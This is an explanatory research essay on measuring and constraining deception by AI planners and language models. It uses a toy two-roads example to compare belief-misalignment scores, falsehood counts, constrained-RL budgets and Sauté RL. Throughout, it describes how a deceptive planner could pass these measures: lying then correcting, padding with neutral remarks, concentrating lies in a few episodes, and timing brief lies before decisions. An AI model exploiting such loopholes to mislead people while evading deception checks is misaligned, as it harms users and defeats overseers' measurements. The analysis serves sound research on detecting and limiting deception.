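They see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on comparisons people make after seeing the outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did. It proves that, under certain conditions, this training is guaranteed to produce systems that deceptively inflate their performance, go to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both.

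The analogy with an end check is close in that both evaluate a whole episode using the person's state of mind at the end, and neither restricts how the person got there. The observer on the two roads also fits the formal model, since θ includes beliefs. But the system benefits from Bob's change of mind only if it lasts until the end, whereas the false belief created by the planner's lie has to be corrected by then. An end check that compared beliefs with the truth would therefore catch an inflated performance if the evaluator still believed in it, but not if the system had already corrected that belief.

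The road problem also differs from Bob's in that there is a fact about which road is open, so anyone with the record can tell which of the observer's beliefs was wrong. No fact settles whether Bob's old or new preferences should count, and Carroll and colleagues show that there may be no policy that is best according to both. This is why a retrospective judgement could work well for the roads even though it fails for Bob. After seeing the record, the observer knows that it took a blocked road and received 0 when it could have had 10. If the rule used the observer's judgement at step 3 of how the episode had gone, rather than its belief at that step, the judgement would count against the misleading plan.

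Carroll and colleagues also consider an objective that applies to the whole path, requiring the person's cognitive states to develop just as they would if the system did nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) also argue for governing how preferences develop over time, but they would permit influence that people endorse on reflection. In the two-road example, the stricter requirement would keep the belief error at 0.5 throughout. This would rule out both the lie at step 1 and the early disclosure that would have given the observer its full 10.

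## How published belief measures score a corrected belief

Belief misalignment, the score that uses only a listener's first and last beliefs, comes from a study by Abdulhai and colleagues that compares five measures of deception in dialogue and then trains a language model against one of them. In the study's generated dialogues, one model plays a speaker with a goal, such as a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and another plays a listener who is not told to be suspicious. The speaker corresponds to the planner and the listener to the observer. Each dialogue concerns a short list of features that are either true or false, such as whether the house has a garage. A third model estimates the listener's belief about each feature before the conversation and after each of the speaker's utterances.

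Their formal model has a naive listener, who assumes that whatever the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε. When ε is 0.1, this listener is the same as the observer in the two-roads example.

### Three formulas

Let n be the number of utterances the speaker makes, φ the list of true values, and b_t the listener's beliefs after utterance t, with b_0 the beliefs at the start. The bars ‖ ‖ mean the sum of the absolute differences across all the features. Then

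falsehood count = (1/n) Σ [1 if utterance t is false, otherwise 0]

deceptive regret = (1/n) Σ ‖b_t − b_{t−1}‖

belief misalignment = (1/n) (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖)

where the sums run from t = 1 to n. The other two measures ask a judge model whether each utterance is deceptive, or how deceptive it is on a scale from 1 to 5, and average the answers.

The name "deceptive regret" is confusing because the formula contains no payoffs, whereas a 2024 definition by an overlapping group of researchers concerns what the listener loses. The formula gives the average size of the belief change per utterance, so "belief change" would be a better name. Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's error from start to finish, divided by the number of utterances. Subtracting the initial error avoids blaming the speaker for ignorance or mistaken beliefs the listener already had.

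With a single feature, ‖φ − b_t‖ is just the belief error, e_t, now counted by utterance. One could try to capture the middle of the conversation by adding up the changes in error after every utterance, but the sum is

(e_1 − e_0) + (e_2 − e_1) + … + (e_n − e_{n−1}) = e_n − e_0.

Each intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Abdulhai and colleagues point this out in an appendix and treat it as a convenience, because it lets them compute the score with one subtraction.

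The same cancellation occurs in training with potential shaping, a standard reinforcement learning technique. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that over a trajectory of T steps this changes the total return only by γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If Φ is minus the belief error and there is no discounting, the designer rewards each fall in error and penalises each rise. The planner gets feedback at each turn, but for a given starting belief, the total of that feedback depends only on the final belief.

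### Scores for the two roads

To compare plans on the two roads, suppose the planner always speaks twice, at steps 1 and 3, and makes a neutral remark when it has nothing else to say. Showing the record counts as a true utterance.

| Utterances at steps 1 and 3 | Falsehood count | Belief change | Belief misalignment | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "South", neutral remark | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
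| "South", record | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Neutral remark, neutral remark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 on average |
| Neutral remark, record | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 5 on average |
| Record, neutral remark | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 10 |

Misleading the observer and then correcting it scores (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25 on belief misalignment. A negative score means that the speaker left the listener better informed, so the plan looks helpful. Showing the record at step 1 also scores −0.25, although the observer gets 10 under that plan and 0 when it is misled first.

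Belief change has the opposite fault, because it penalises the correction more heavily than the lie. The lie moves the observer's belief by 0.4 and the record moves it back by 0.9, for a score of (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65, while leaving the lie in place scores only 0.2. Even the honest plan scores 0.25, slightly worse than an uncorrected lie, because telling people something new also changes their beliefs.

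The falsehood count includes the lie in both of the first two rows. Both rows get the same score because the count doesn't depend on the observer's belief, so a lie that nobody believed would also score 0.5. The count also excludes deception by true statements. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent answers a question about a laptop's touchscreen by praising its "vibrant, responsive panel". The laptop has no touchscreen, but the agent never claims it does.

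These faults would affect what a planner learns. Suppose a designer chooses a weight λ and subtracts λ times the score from the planner's payoff. Under belief misalignment, the uncorrected lie is worth 6 − 0.2λ and the corrected lie 5 + 0.25λ, so the planner starts to correct its lies once λ passes about 2.2. No larger weight makes it stop lying, because early disclosure is worth −1 + 0.25λ, which is always 6 less than the corrected lie. This penalty therefore has the same result as the end check. Under belief change, the planner lies without correcting until λ reaches 15 and then stays silent. Under the falsehood count, it also turns to silence, at a weight of 6. None of the three measures gets the planner to show the record before the observer chooses, at any weight.

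All three formulas also divide by the number of utterances, so a planner can dilute its score by adding neutral remarks. If it says "south" and then makes nine neutral remarks, belief misalignment drops from 0.2 to 0.04, even though the observer's belief is just as wrong.

The study's project page, *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, describes belief misalignment as a discrepancy measured over all time-steps, but the formula does not measure it that way. An average over time would include the error caused by the lie, but the result depends on which moments are averaged. Over steps 1 to 3, the corrected lie gives an average error of 0.6 and silence gives 0.5. Over the two moments just after the planner speaks, the corrected lie gives 0.45 and silence gives 0.5, so lying scores better than saying nothing. The second average leaves out step 2,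 when the observer was misled and the planner was quiet.

Another approach is not to add anything up. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditing AI systems and applies it to deception in conversation. A transcript fails if it contains even one material misrepresentation, meaning one whose correction would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. The paper states that a later correction does not by itself undo an earlier misrepresentation, so both lying plans on the two roads would fail. The uncorrected lie would also fail a separate criterion, which covers speakers who should have corrected themselves and didn't, but the overall verdict would be the same.

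This rule depends on someone recognising the misrepresentation, which is difficult. Fogliato and colleagues had different models judge the same 120 GPT-5.5 conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. GPT-5.5 passed 82% of its own conversations, close to Opus 4.7, but the two disagreed about 26 transcripts.

### What the cancellation is good for

An example in the appendix to Abdulhai and colleagues' paper shows why one might want beliefs from the middle of a conversation to cancel out of the score. A buyer initially believes that a house is big, is in a quiet neighbourhood, and has a garage, a basement and a backyard. The house has no garage or basement. The seller answers every question truthfully, and the number of features the buyer is wrong about starts at 2, stays at 2, then falls to 1 and 0. Belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, which is an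 appropriate score for an honest seller.

The same seller scores 2 on belief change, which usually ranges from 0 to 2.5 for this task. The paper attributes this score to the buyer's poor starting beliefs, but they account for only part of it. The buyer's estimated beliefs change six times, and two of those changes are the buyer learning about the garage and the basement. The other four concern the backyard and the neighbourhood. The buyer is right about both at the start, wrong about each for one turn, and right again afterwards, though the seller never said anything false about either. The buyer may have been confused, or the model estimating the buyer's beliefs may have made errors.

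Belief misalignment does not count these detours, which makes it much less sensitive to errors in estimating beliefs partway through. But a corrected lie also moves belief away from the truth and back again. A measure that counted every move away from the truth, feature by feature, would detect the lie in the two-roads example, but it would also attribute to this seller two false beliefs that the seller's words do not explain. Measuring the middle of a conversation therefore requires better estimates of belief than measuring only the ends, as well as a way to tell which changes the speaker caused.

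Cancellation happens across features as well as over time. The formula adds the errors on all five features with equal weight, so a seller could correct the buyer about the garage and the basement, lie about the noise, and still get a negative score. If the buyer cares only about noise, the two corrections don't make up for the lie.

### What the study found

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measures on four tasks: the house showing, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The researchers then computed how strongly each measure correlated with the ratings.

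| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Belief change ("deceptive regret") | 0.738 |
| Deception count | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | 0.584 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs did best, which supports assessing deception by its effects on people. But the gap between these two measures is small for a sample of 60. The comparison is also weak evidence about corrected lies, since the study did not set out to collect dialogues in which a speaker misleads someone and later tells the truth. When a false belief persists to the end of a dialogue, the final belief contains most of what an annotator would object to, so a measure that uses only that belief can agree well with human judgement. One would need to have people rate pairs of dialogues with the same ending, one honest throughout and one with a corrected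 lie in the middle, to find out whether they see a difference that belief misalignment cannot measure.

The paper then uses belief misalignment as a training signal in the house-showing task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now dated model, was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with the reward computed after each conversation ended. The algorithm that worked best, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), reduced belief misalignment to 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 of the standard instruction-tuned version. Task reward was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though the paper describes this as no significant sacrifice and the scores vary a lot between dialogues. A simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues, kept task reward at 0.52 and reached a misalignment of 0.25. Prompting for honesty was less dependable. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct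 had a misalignment of 0.75 when told to be truthful and 0.68 without that instruction.

The percentage is easy to misread because these scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Raw scores in the house-showing task generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a conversation that leaves the buyer's error unchanged scores about 0.67, so 0.49 and 0.11 both mean that buyers ended up better informed than they started. The trained model would still be more informative, but "77.6% less deception" would be misleading. The study also reports only belief misalignment for the trained models, which is what it trained them to reduce, so it is unclear from the results whether the trained seller told the truth from the beginning or sometimes misled buyers and corrected them at the end.

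### When the final belief is enough

This may not matter much for the house showing. Measuring belief only at the end is adequate if the listener makes no commitment before the speaker's last utterance and the speaker cannot add anything between the measurement and the decision. The listener then acts on the belief that was measured, so a speaker who wants to profit from a false belief has to leave it in place when the conversation ends, and the measure will detect it. In the two-roads example, the observer commits at step 2 and the planner speaks again at step 3, so the condition fails.

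In the house-showing task, the buyer talks to the seller and then decides whether to visit. The visit may well correct the buyer's belief about the size of the house, though only after wasting the buyer's time, but the study measures the belief before the visit. The trained seller therefore could not benefit from a lie and then correct it after the buyer decided. The same reward could teach a seller to do this in a setting where buyers commit earlier.

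The charity task also meets the condition. After up to ten rounds of conversation, the listener decides how much of a $2 bonus to give away. The nutrition task meets it too, at least in the published example, where the patient hears about each method in turn and announces a choice in the last message. In all three tasks, a lie that the speaker corrects before the decision does the listener no harm in the task itself, but on the belief view of deception it is still a wrong, and the score leaves it out.

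In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, two agents divide a set of books, hats and balls, each knowing only how much the items are worth to itself, and either can make an offer at every turn. Only the final agreement earns points, so an early concession is not binding. But a false belief about what the other agent wants can shape the offers that lead to the agreement, and an agent might find it hard to take back a concession once the other expects it. The final belief may then be accurate even though an earlier, false one determined much of the deal.

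A longer negotiation, included as an extra example, shows how this could work. Two countries share a river, and Country A cares most about irrigation but claims that hydropower is now its priority. Partway through, Country B accepts monthly data reports instead of the joint oversight body it had requested, and later it lets A keep its full irrigation volume. A ends with a utility of 0.74 and B with 0.38, and the dialogue has a high misalignment score of 0.72. Country A sends the last message, a short confirmation of the deal. If A had used that message to admit that irrigation was its priority, B's final belief would have been accurate and the score would have fallen, even though A would still have kept the water.

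## Limits on each step, on the total and on the running total

A score based on the observer's first and last beliefs leaves out what happens in between. Research on safe reinforcement learning offers several ways to limit events partway through an episode. This research usually deals with collisions, damage and empty fuel tanks, but the same limits can apply to beliefs if we can measure how wrong the observer is at each step.

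The framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary MDP and sets a limit for each. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a cost function in the same form as a reward function, so each move from one state to the next has a cost, c_t, as well as a reward. The planner chooses the best policy that keeps the costs within the limits. If the cost depends on what the observer believes, the state has to include that belief, as in Ornik and Topcu's model. Ornik and Topcu assume a finite number of possible beliefs, which keeps the enlarged problem finite. In the two-road example, the belief error can only be 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

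Suppose the limits apply to the excess error, e_t − 0.5, which is how much more wrong the observer is at step t than at the start. This is a simple measure of the error the planner caused, because nobody else tells the observer anything before the episode ends.

### Five kinds of limit

In the table, γ is the discount factor, E is the average over the episodes a policy could produce, P is probability, and d, w and δ are numbers the designer chooses. "Every episode" means every episode that has any chance of happening under the policy.

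| Limit | Condition | What it restricts when the cost is belief error caused by the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted total | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d | The error caused on average, with later error counting for less |
| Total on every trajectory | Σ c_t ≤ d in every episode | The error caused in any one episode, added up at the end |
| Chance constraint | P(c_t > w at one or more steps) ≤ δ | How often the planner makes the observer badly wrong, even briefly |
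| Per-step limit | c_t ≤ w at every step of every episode | How wrong the planner makes the observer at any moment |
| Running-total limit | c_1 + … + c_t ≤ d at every step t of every episode | The error caused so far, at every point in the episode |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives versions of the first four and describes the expected total as one of the most popular. This limit is soft because it allows a policy's total to go far above it as long as this happens rarely enough (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

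A chance constraint also allows rare violations, but it limits how many episodes contain a violation, regardless of how severe it is. An episode in which the observer is slightly too wrong for one step counts as much as one in which the observer is badly wrong throughout. Chance constraints are hard to work with directly, so some researchers limit the expected number of bad steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one bad step, so the substitute is safe but can be too strict. Suppose the planner lies in one episode out of ten, and each lie misleads the observer for two steps before the planner corrects it. The probability that the observer is ever misled is 0.1, but the expected number of misled steps is 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, the substitute would allow this lie in only one episode out of twenty. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*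 (2026) notes that a suitable cumulative limit can imply a chance constraint, although the two are not equivalent. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another version, which limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold.

The per-step limit suits cases where good behaviour at other times cannot make up for a single violation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass is on a stable surface. Dropping the glass once breaks it, however carefully the robot carried it before.

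The limit on the running total, called an anytime constraint, comes from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024). In the paper's example, a car uses fuel on each road and refuels at stations, which count as negative costs. The car can't run on fuel it will buy later, so its net fuel use has to stay within the limit at every point of the journey.

A designer can also apply different limits to different parts of a task. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trains a simulated cleaner that can raise its score by covering dirt or by picking it up and never taking it to the bin. Covered dirt counts toward a limit at every step, while undelivered dirt counts only at the last step. This makes sense because a cleaner that does the job properly has to carry dirt for a while but never needs to cover it.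 If a cleaner covered dirt and uncovered it just before the end, every step in between would still count.

### When a correction earns credit

The five possible plans for the two roads have these costs:

| Plan | Excess error at steps 1 to 3 | Signed total | Highest running total | Total of positive excess | Planner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "south", never corrects | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
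| Says "south", shows the record at step 3 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Stays silent throughout | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 on average |
| Stays silent, shows the record at step 3 | 0, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 on average |
| Shows the record at step 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The signed total lets accurate beliefs offset false ones. After a lie and a correction, it is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. One more step of correct belief would lower it to −0.2. A limit of zero on the final total would then permit the lie, even though the observer had still taken the blocked road and received nothing. The running total reaches 0.8 at step 2, before the observer commits, and later steps cannot change that.

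A running-total limit therefore stops the planner from lying first and earning the credit afterwards, but it doesn't stop the planner from earning the credit first. Suppose that the observer travels every day, as in the example of evening checks, and that the running total carries over from one day to the next with a limit of zero. If the planner shows the record early on the first day, the total falls to −1.5. The planner can then lie and correct itself on each of the next three days, because the total peaks at −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1. A fourth lie would take it to 0.2, which is over the limit. Over the four days the observer receives 10, whereas it would have received 20 on average if the planner had stayed silent.

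The remedy is to count only positive excess, so that an accurate belief leaves the total unchanged instead of lowering it. The lie then adds 0.8 to the total whether or not the planner later corrects it, plus another 0.4 for each further step that the planner leaves it in place. The running total can never fall, so it is highest at the end. Limiting the running total therefore permits exactly the same plans as limiting the total in every episode. Wachi and colleagues use the same fact to convert a limit on a total into a limit on each step, where each step's cost may not exceed what remains of the budget. Their proof requires that costs are never negative.

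A limit on the running total still matters if the allowance grows over time. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, study a game of Twenty Questions in which the player answering may lie up to a fixed fraction of the time. If the limit applies only to the total number of lies, the questioner can always find the answer when the fraction is below one-third. Applying the limit at every point in the game raises that threshold to one-half.

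At a fraction of 0.4, for example, ten answers may include four lies under either rule. Under the total limit, the first four answers could all be false. Under the running limit, as Dhagat, Gács and Winkler define it in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (1991), the first two answers must be true and only one of the first four can be false. The liar can tell the same number of lies but has less control over when, and the questioner, who loses under the total limit, wins under the running limit. This questioner knows the limit and reasons about which answers might be lies, so a naive observer would benefit less from the running limit.

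### What an average permits

A limit on an expected total applies to the policy as a whole, so the planner can concentrate its permitted error in a few episodes. Suppose the expected total of positive excess may not exceed 0.08. A single lie produces an excess of 0.8, but the planner can lie and correct itself in one episode out of ten and stay silent in the rest, for an average excess of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Its average payoff rises from 3 to 3.2. In the episodes with a lie, the observer does no better than it would have done without any rule.

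Corrections can even make the observer worse off under such a limit. An uncorrected lie counts 1.2 toward the limit, so the planner could tell one in only fifteen episodes. That would also give the planner 3.2 on average, while the observer would receive about 4.67. If the planner corrects its lies, it can tell them more often, and the observer's average falls to 4.5. The corrections come too late to help with the choice of road and only reduce how much each lie counts toward the limit.

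*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much damage can vary between episodes. In its simplest example, an agent gains one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time it goes left, and the episode ends when it goes right. If no episode may have more than five units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If the limit of five applies to the average, the paper's best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. About a third of episodes then have more than five units of damage, and one in six has none.

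The agent may even know that it is about to exceed the limit. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023), by Ho, Becker and colleagues, a rover must choose between two tunnels while keeping its expected wheel damage to at most 5. The higher-reward tunnel has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, in which case it causes damage of 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it detects rocks, the expected damage rises to 8, but the best policy still sends the rover in, because the average over both possible readings is 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They prevent it by requiring the damage so far plus the expected future damage to stay within the limit after every possible history. The same rule with a limit of 0.08 on excess error would forbid the lie on the two roads, because saying "south" immediately causes an excess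 error of 0.4.

A limit on the average is even weaker if the costs are signed. With a limit of zero on the expected signed total, the planner's best policy is to lie and correct itself in five episodes out of six and show the record early in the sixth. The average cost is (5 × 0.3 − 1.5)/6 = 0, and the planner's average payoff is 4, compared with 3 for silence. The observer receives 10 in one episode and nothing in the other five, or about 1.67 on average.

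Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem in language models, where very safe answers to some prompts make up for unsafe answers to others. They call it "safety compensation". One answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5 satisfy an average limit of zero, though the second is unsafe. They tested several training methods on Llama3.2-3B, a small and now dated model. A method that limited the average cost brought it down to −6.92, well within the limit of zero, but only 76.74% of individual answers met that limit. When they counted only positive costs in training, the share rose to 91.46%. GPT-4, acting as a separate judge, rated fewer answers safe: 45.91% with the first method and 68.60% with the second.

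In principle, Peng and colleagues require the average positive cost to be zero, which is possible only if every answer meets the limit. If the average is allowed to be above zero, some answers can again be much worse than others. Counting only positive costs prevents good episodes from offsetting bad ones, but a planner could still use its whole allowance on a few lies.

### Later errors and errors with other causes

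Most work on expected totals discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the positive excess from a corrected lie is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.684. The same lie told ten steps later would add about 0.24, although it would do the observer just as much harm. If the excess is discounted more heavily than the planner's rewards, the planner has a reason to put its lies off. Discounting can also keep an unlimited number of lies within a fixed limit on the total. With three steps to a day, a planner that lied every day forever would have a discounted total of about 2.52.

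There is one good reason to discount, which is that the interaction might stop at any time and later errors might never happen. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that a discounted total is equivalent to an undiscounted one over an episode of random length, which has the same chance of ending after each step. Discounting makes less sense for the two roads, where everyone knows the episode has three steps.

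The designer also has to choose between measuring all of the observer's error and only the error that the planner caused. If the measure were e_t itself, silence would add 0.5 at every step, or 1.5 over the episode, while the corrected lie would total 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8. With one more step, silence would total 2 and the lie would still total 1.8, so the rule would favour the lie. Subtracting the initial error, as Abdulhai and colleagues do, avoids this.

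However, the initial error is sometimes the wrong baseline. Suppose the planner covers a road sign that would have shown the observer the truth just before step 2. The belief error stays at 0.5, so the excess is zero, even though the planner has kept the observer from learning which road is open. Or suppose the planner stays silent and a stranger says "south". The error rises to 0.9, and the rule penalizes the planner for an increase it did not cause. A better baseline is the error the observer would have had at each step if the planner had done nothing. The excess would then be 0.5 at step 2 for covering the sign and zero for the stranger's lie. The designer has to estimate this baseline, because nobody sees what the observer would have believed.

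### A strict limit or a budget

A per-step limit of 0.5 on the belief error rules out the lie, since the error reaches 0.9 at step 1. The planner's best remaining plan is to stay silent, which gives the observer 5 on average. Silence is within the limit, which requires only that the observer be no worse informed than at the start. The limit has to apply to each episode separately. If it applied to each step's average error across episodes, a limit of 0.54 would allow the planner to lie in one episode out of ten and stay silent in the rest, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

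A lower limit would be needed to make the planner disclose the truth. With a limit of 0.1 from step 1 onwards, early disclosure is the only permitted plan, and the observer receives 10. But a limit can be too low for the planner to meet. A planner that had no record and could only say "north" could not reduce the error below 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 would leave it with no permitted plan.

The main argument for a budget is that some false inferences are unavoidable, even when the planner is honest. Suppose the planner doesn't have the record until step 3, but at step 1 it can share a sensor reading that is right nine times out of ten. An observer that follows the reading will take the open road nine times out of ten and receive 9 on average, compared with 5 if it must guess. But one reading in ten will be wrong and raise the belief error to 0.9. A per-step limit of 0.5 with no exceptions would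 therefore forbid the planner to share the reading. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn more generally that a cost limit at or below zero can lead to poor performance. Ho and colleagues likewise consider worst-case limits too conservative when the agent is uncertain about the state of the world.

A strict limit could also forbid useful simplifications. A teacher may say that the planets move in circles and introduce ellipses a few lessons later. This makes the pupils' beliefs about the shape of an orbit worse for a while, but helps them learn the rest of the subject faster. A deception budget, a limit on the total belief error that the planner may cause, would allow this as long as the teacher didn't do it too often or for too long.

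The objection to a budget is that a good planner will use it to mislead the observer where it gains the most. McMahan and Zhu show that planning under a running-total limit includes the knapsack problem, in which someone packing a bag chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. For a deceptive planner, the items are lies, their values are what the planner gains, and their weights are the belief errors they cause. If the planner has a budget of 0.8 for two days and stands to gain 6 from a wrong turn on the first day and 20 from one on the second, it will save its lie for the second day. If it gains at the observer's expense, as a cheating seller does, the second day is also when being misled harms the observer most.

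A budget that counts error step by step also encourages short lies. The planner can influence a decision while using the least of the budget by lying just before the observer decides and correcting the lie immediately afterwards. Michael Coscia's false orders in the futures market were so brief that each would have used very little of a budget measured in seconds.

Budgets on other resources lead to similar behaviour. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) limits the energy a team of agents can use while pretending to head for a false goal. Agents that need less energy to move take more deceptive routes.

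The reply is strong because a budget large enough to allow honest mistakes also allows lies. If the planner shares the sensor reading and then shows the record at step 3, it causes an excess error of 0.4 for two steps in one episode out of ten, so the expected total is 0.08. The expected total is also 0.08 if the planner deliberately lies in one episode out of ten and is silent in the rest. No budget on this total can therefore permit the first policy and forbid the second, although the observer receives 9 on average under the first and 4.5 under the second.

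A constrained MDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. One cost could cover errors that the planner couldn't foresee, with a budget large enough to let it share imperfect evidence. Another could cover errors that the planner knew its message would cause, with a limit of zero at every step. The planner could then pass on the reading but not say "south". To apply the second limit, the designer would need to know what the planner knew when it spoke. The teacher would also need an exception, because a teacher who says that orbits are circles knows that they are not.

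## Enforcing a limit that depends on history

To stay within a deception budget, a planner must track how much of the budget it has already used. The current state may not contain that information, because a correction removes the evidence of the earlier error. For example, an observer whose belief error is now zero may have known the truth from the start or been misled for two steps.

### Why the current state is not enough

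*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot that may spend only a limited time in a hazardous area on the way to its goal. Two routes meet the limit, and they cross. If the robot follows one route to the crossing and then switches to the other, it can exceed the limit, so its choice at the crossing has to depend on which route it took to get there.

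The same thing can happen on the two roads. Suppose the positive excess error may total at most 0.8 over two days. On the first day the planner has no record until step 3, so at step 1 it passes on a sensor reading that is right nine times out of ten. If the reading is wrong, the observer is misled for two steps, which uses up all 0.8. On the second day a different road may be open, the observer's belief is back at 0.5, the observer is still naive, and the planner knows the answer from the start. A lie followed by a correction would add 0.8 to the total. The planner can therefore lie without exceeding the limit only if the first day's reading was right, but the state on the second morning is the same whether the reading was right or wrong.

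| What the planner knows | The limit applies to | Chance of a lie on day 2 | Planner's average payoff on day 2 | Chance of exceeding 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and total so far | Every trajectory | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0 |
| State only | Every trajectory | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| State only | The average | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.09 |

If the limit applies to every trajectory, a planner that knows only the current state can never lie. If the limit applies to the average total, it can lie with probability 0.9, because the expected total is then 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.8. It gets as much reward as the planner that tracks the history, but on 9% of trajectories the total reaches 1.6, twice the limit.

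McMahan and Zhu use an example with this structure to prove that a policy that doesn't depend on past costs can be arbitrarily worse than one that does. In their version, one policy meets the limit on average but spends double the budget a quarter of the time. They can make the overspending as large as they like by making the first cost rarer and larger.

### Sauté RL

The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, whose title is short for "safety augmented", do this for costs that are never negative, such as positive excess error. The remaining budget, z, starts at the full budget d and changes at each step by the rule

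z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ,

where c_t is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by γ restates the budget in terms of the next step's costs, so the same rule applies at every step. With no discounting, as in the paper's own experiments with the method, the rule is plain subtraction.

The planner then treats the pair (s_t, z_t) as the state. The next value of z depends only on the current pair and the action, so the enlarged problem is still an MDP. Ornik and Topcu add the observer's belief to the state in the same way. A planner on the two roads would need to add both z and the belief.

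The last step is to change the reward. Written in terms of rewards rather than the paper's costs, the new reward is

r̃_t = r_t if z_t ≥ 0, and −∞ if z_t < 0.

This removes the separate constraint, so any standard learning algorithm can work on the new problem. In the two-day example, a wrong reading on the first day lowers z from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0. A lie the next morning would lower it to −0.4 before the observer commits to a road, so the planner would never receive its 6. If the first reading was right, z is still 0.8 and the planner can lie, but it must show the record at step 3, because a third step of error would exceed the budget. When an episode has a fixed end, the designer must also check z after the last step, or a violation on that step would go unpenalized.

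Sootla and colleagues prove that if the changed problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so. Learning algorithms cannot use an infinite penalty, so they use a large number, n. As n grows, the optimal value approaches the value under an infinite penalty, but with any fixed n a planner may accept a small chance of overspending if the gain is large enough. In a simulated double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons.

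In a simpler pendulum task, three standard algorithms modified in this way stayed within the budget on every test trajectory, while methods that limit the average did not. In a harder navigation task, a few trajectories still exceeded the budget. Removing z from the state in the double pendulum made the policy too cautious, leaving part of its budget unused. The guarantee applies only to the finished policy, so a learner may exceed the budget many times during training.

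Later methods use the remaining budget differently. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses it to rule out actions in advance, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts it into a limit on the next action that also depends on the context and the number of steps left. The method of conversion matters, because dividing 0.8 evenly among the six steps in two days would give a limit of about 0.13 per step, and the planner could never share the sensor reading. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also adds a running balance to the state, but warns that Sauté's requirement of certainty can cause problems for dynamic programming, the standard way of solving an MDP backwards from the end.

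### When the planner has to estimate the belief

Sauté assumes that the planner sees each cost as it occurs. But the planner cannot measure an observer's belief directly. It has to calculate the belief from its model of the observer, so the remaining budget is also an estimate.

Suppose the observer treats "south" as 95% reliable, not 90%. A corrected lie then causes an excess error of 0.45 for two steps, or 0.9 in total, but the planner subtracts only 0.8. It calculates that it has used exactly its budget, when it has exceeded it by 0.1. If it makes the same mistake every day, the gap keeps growing.

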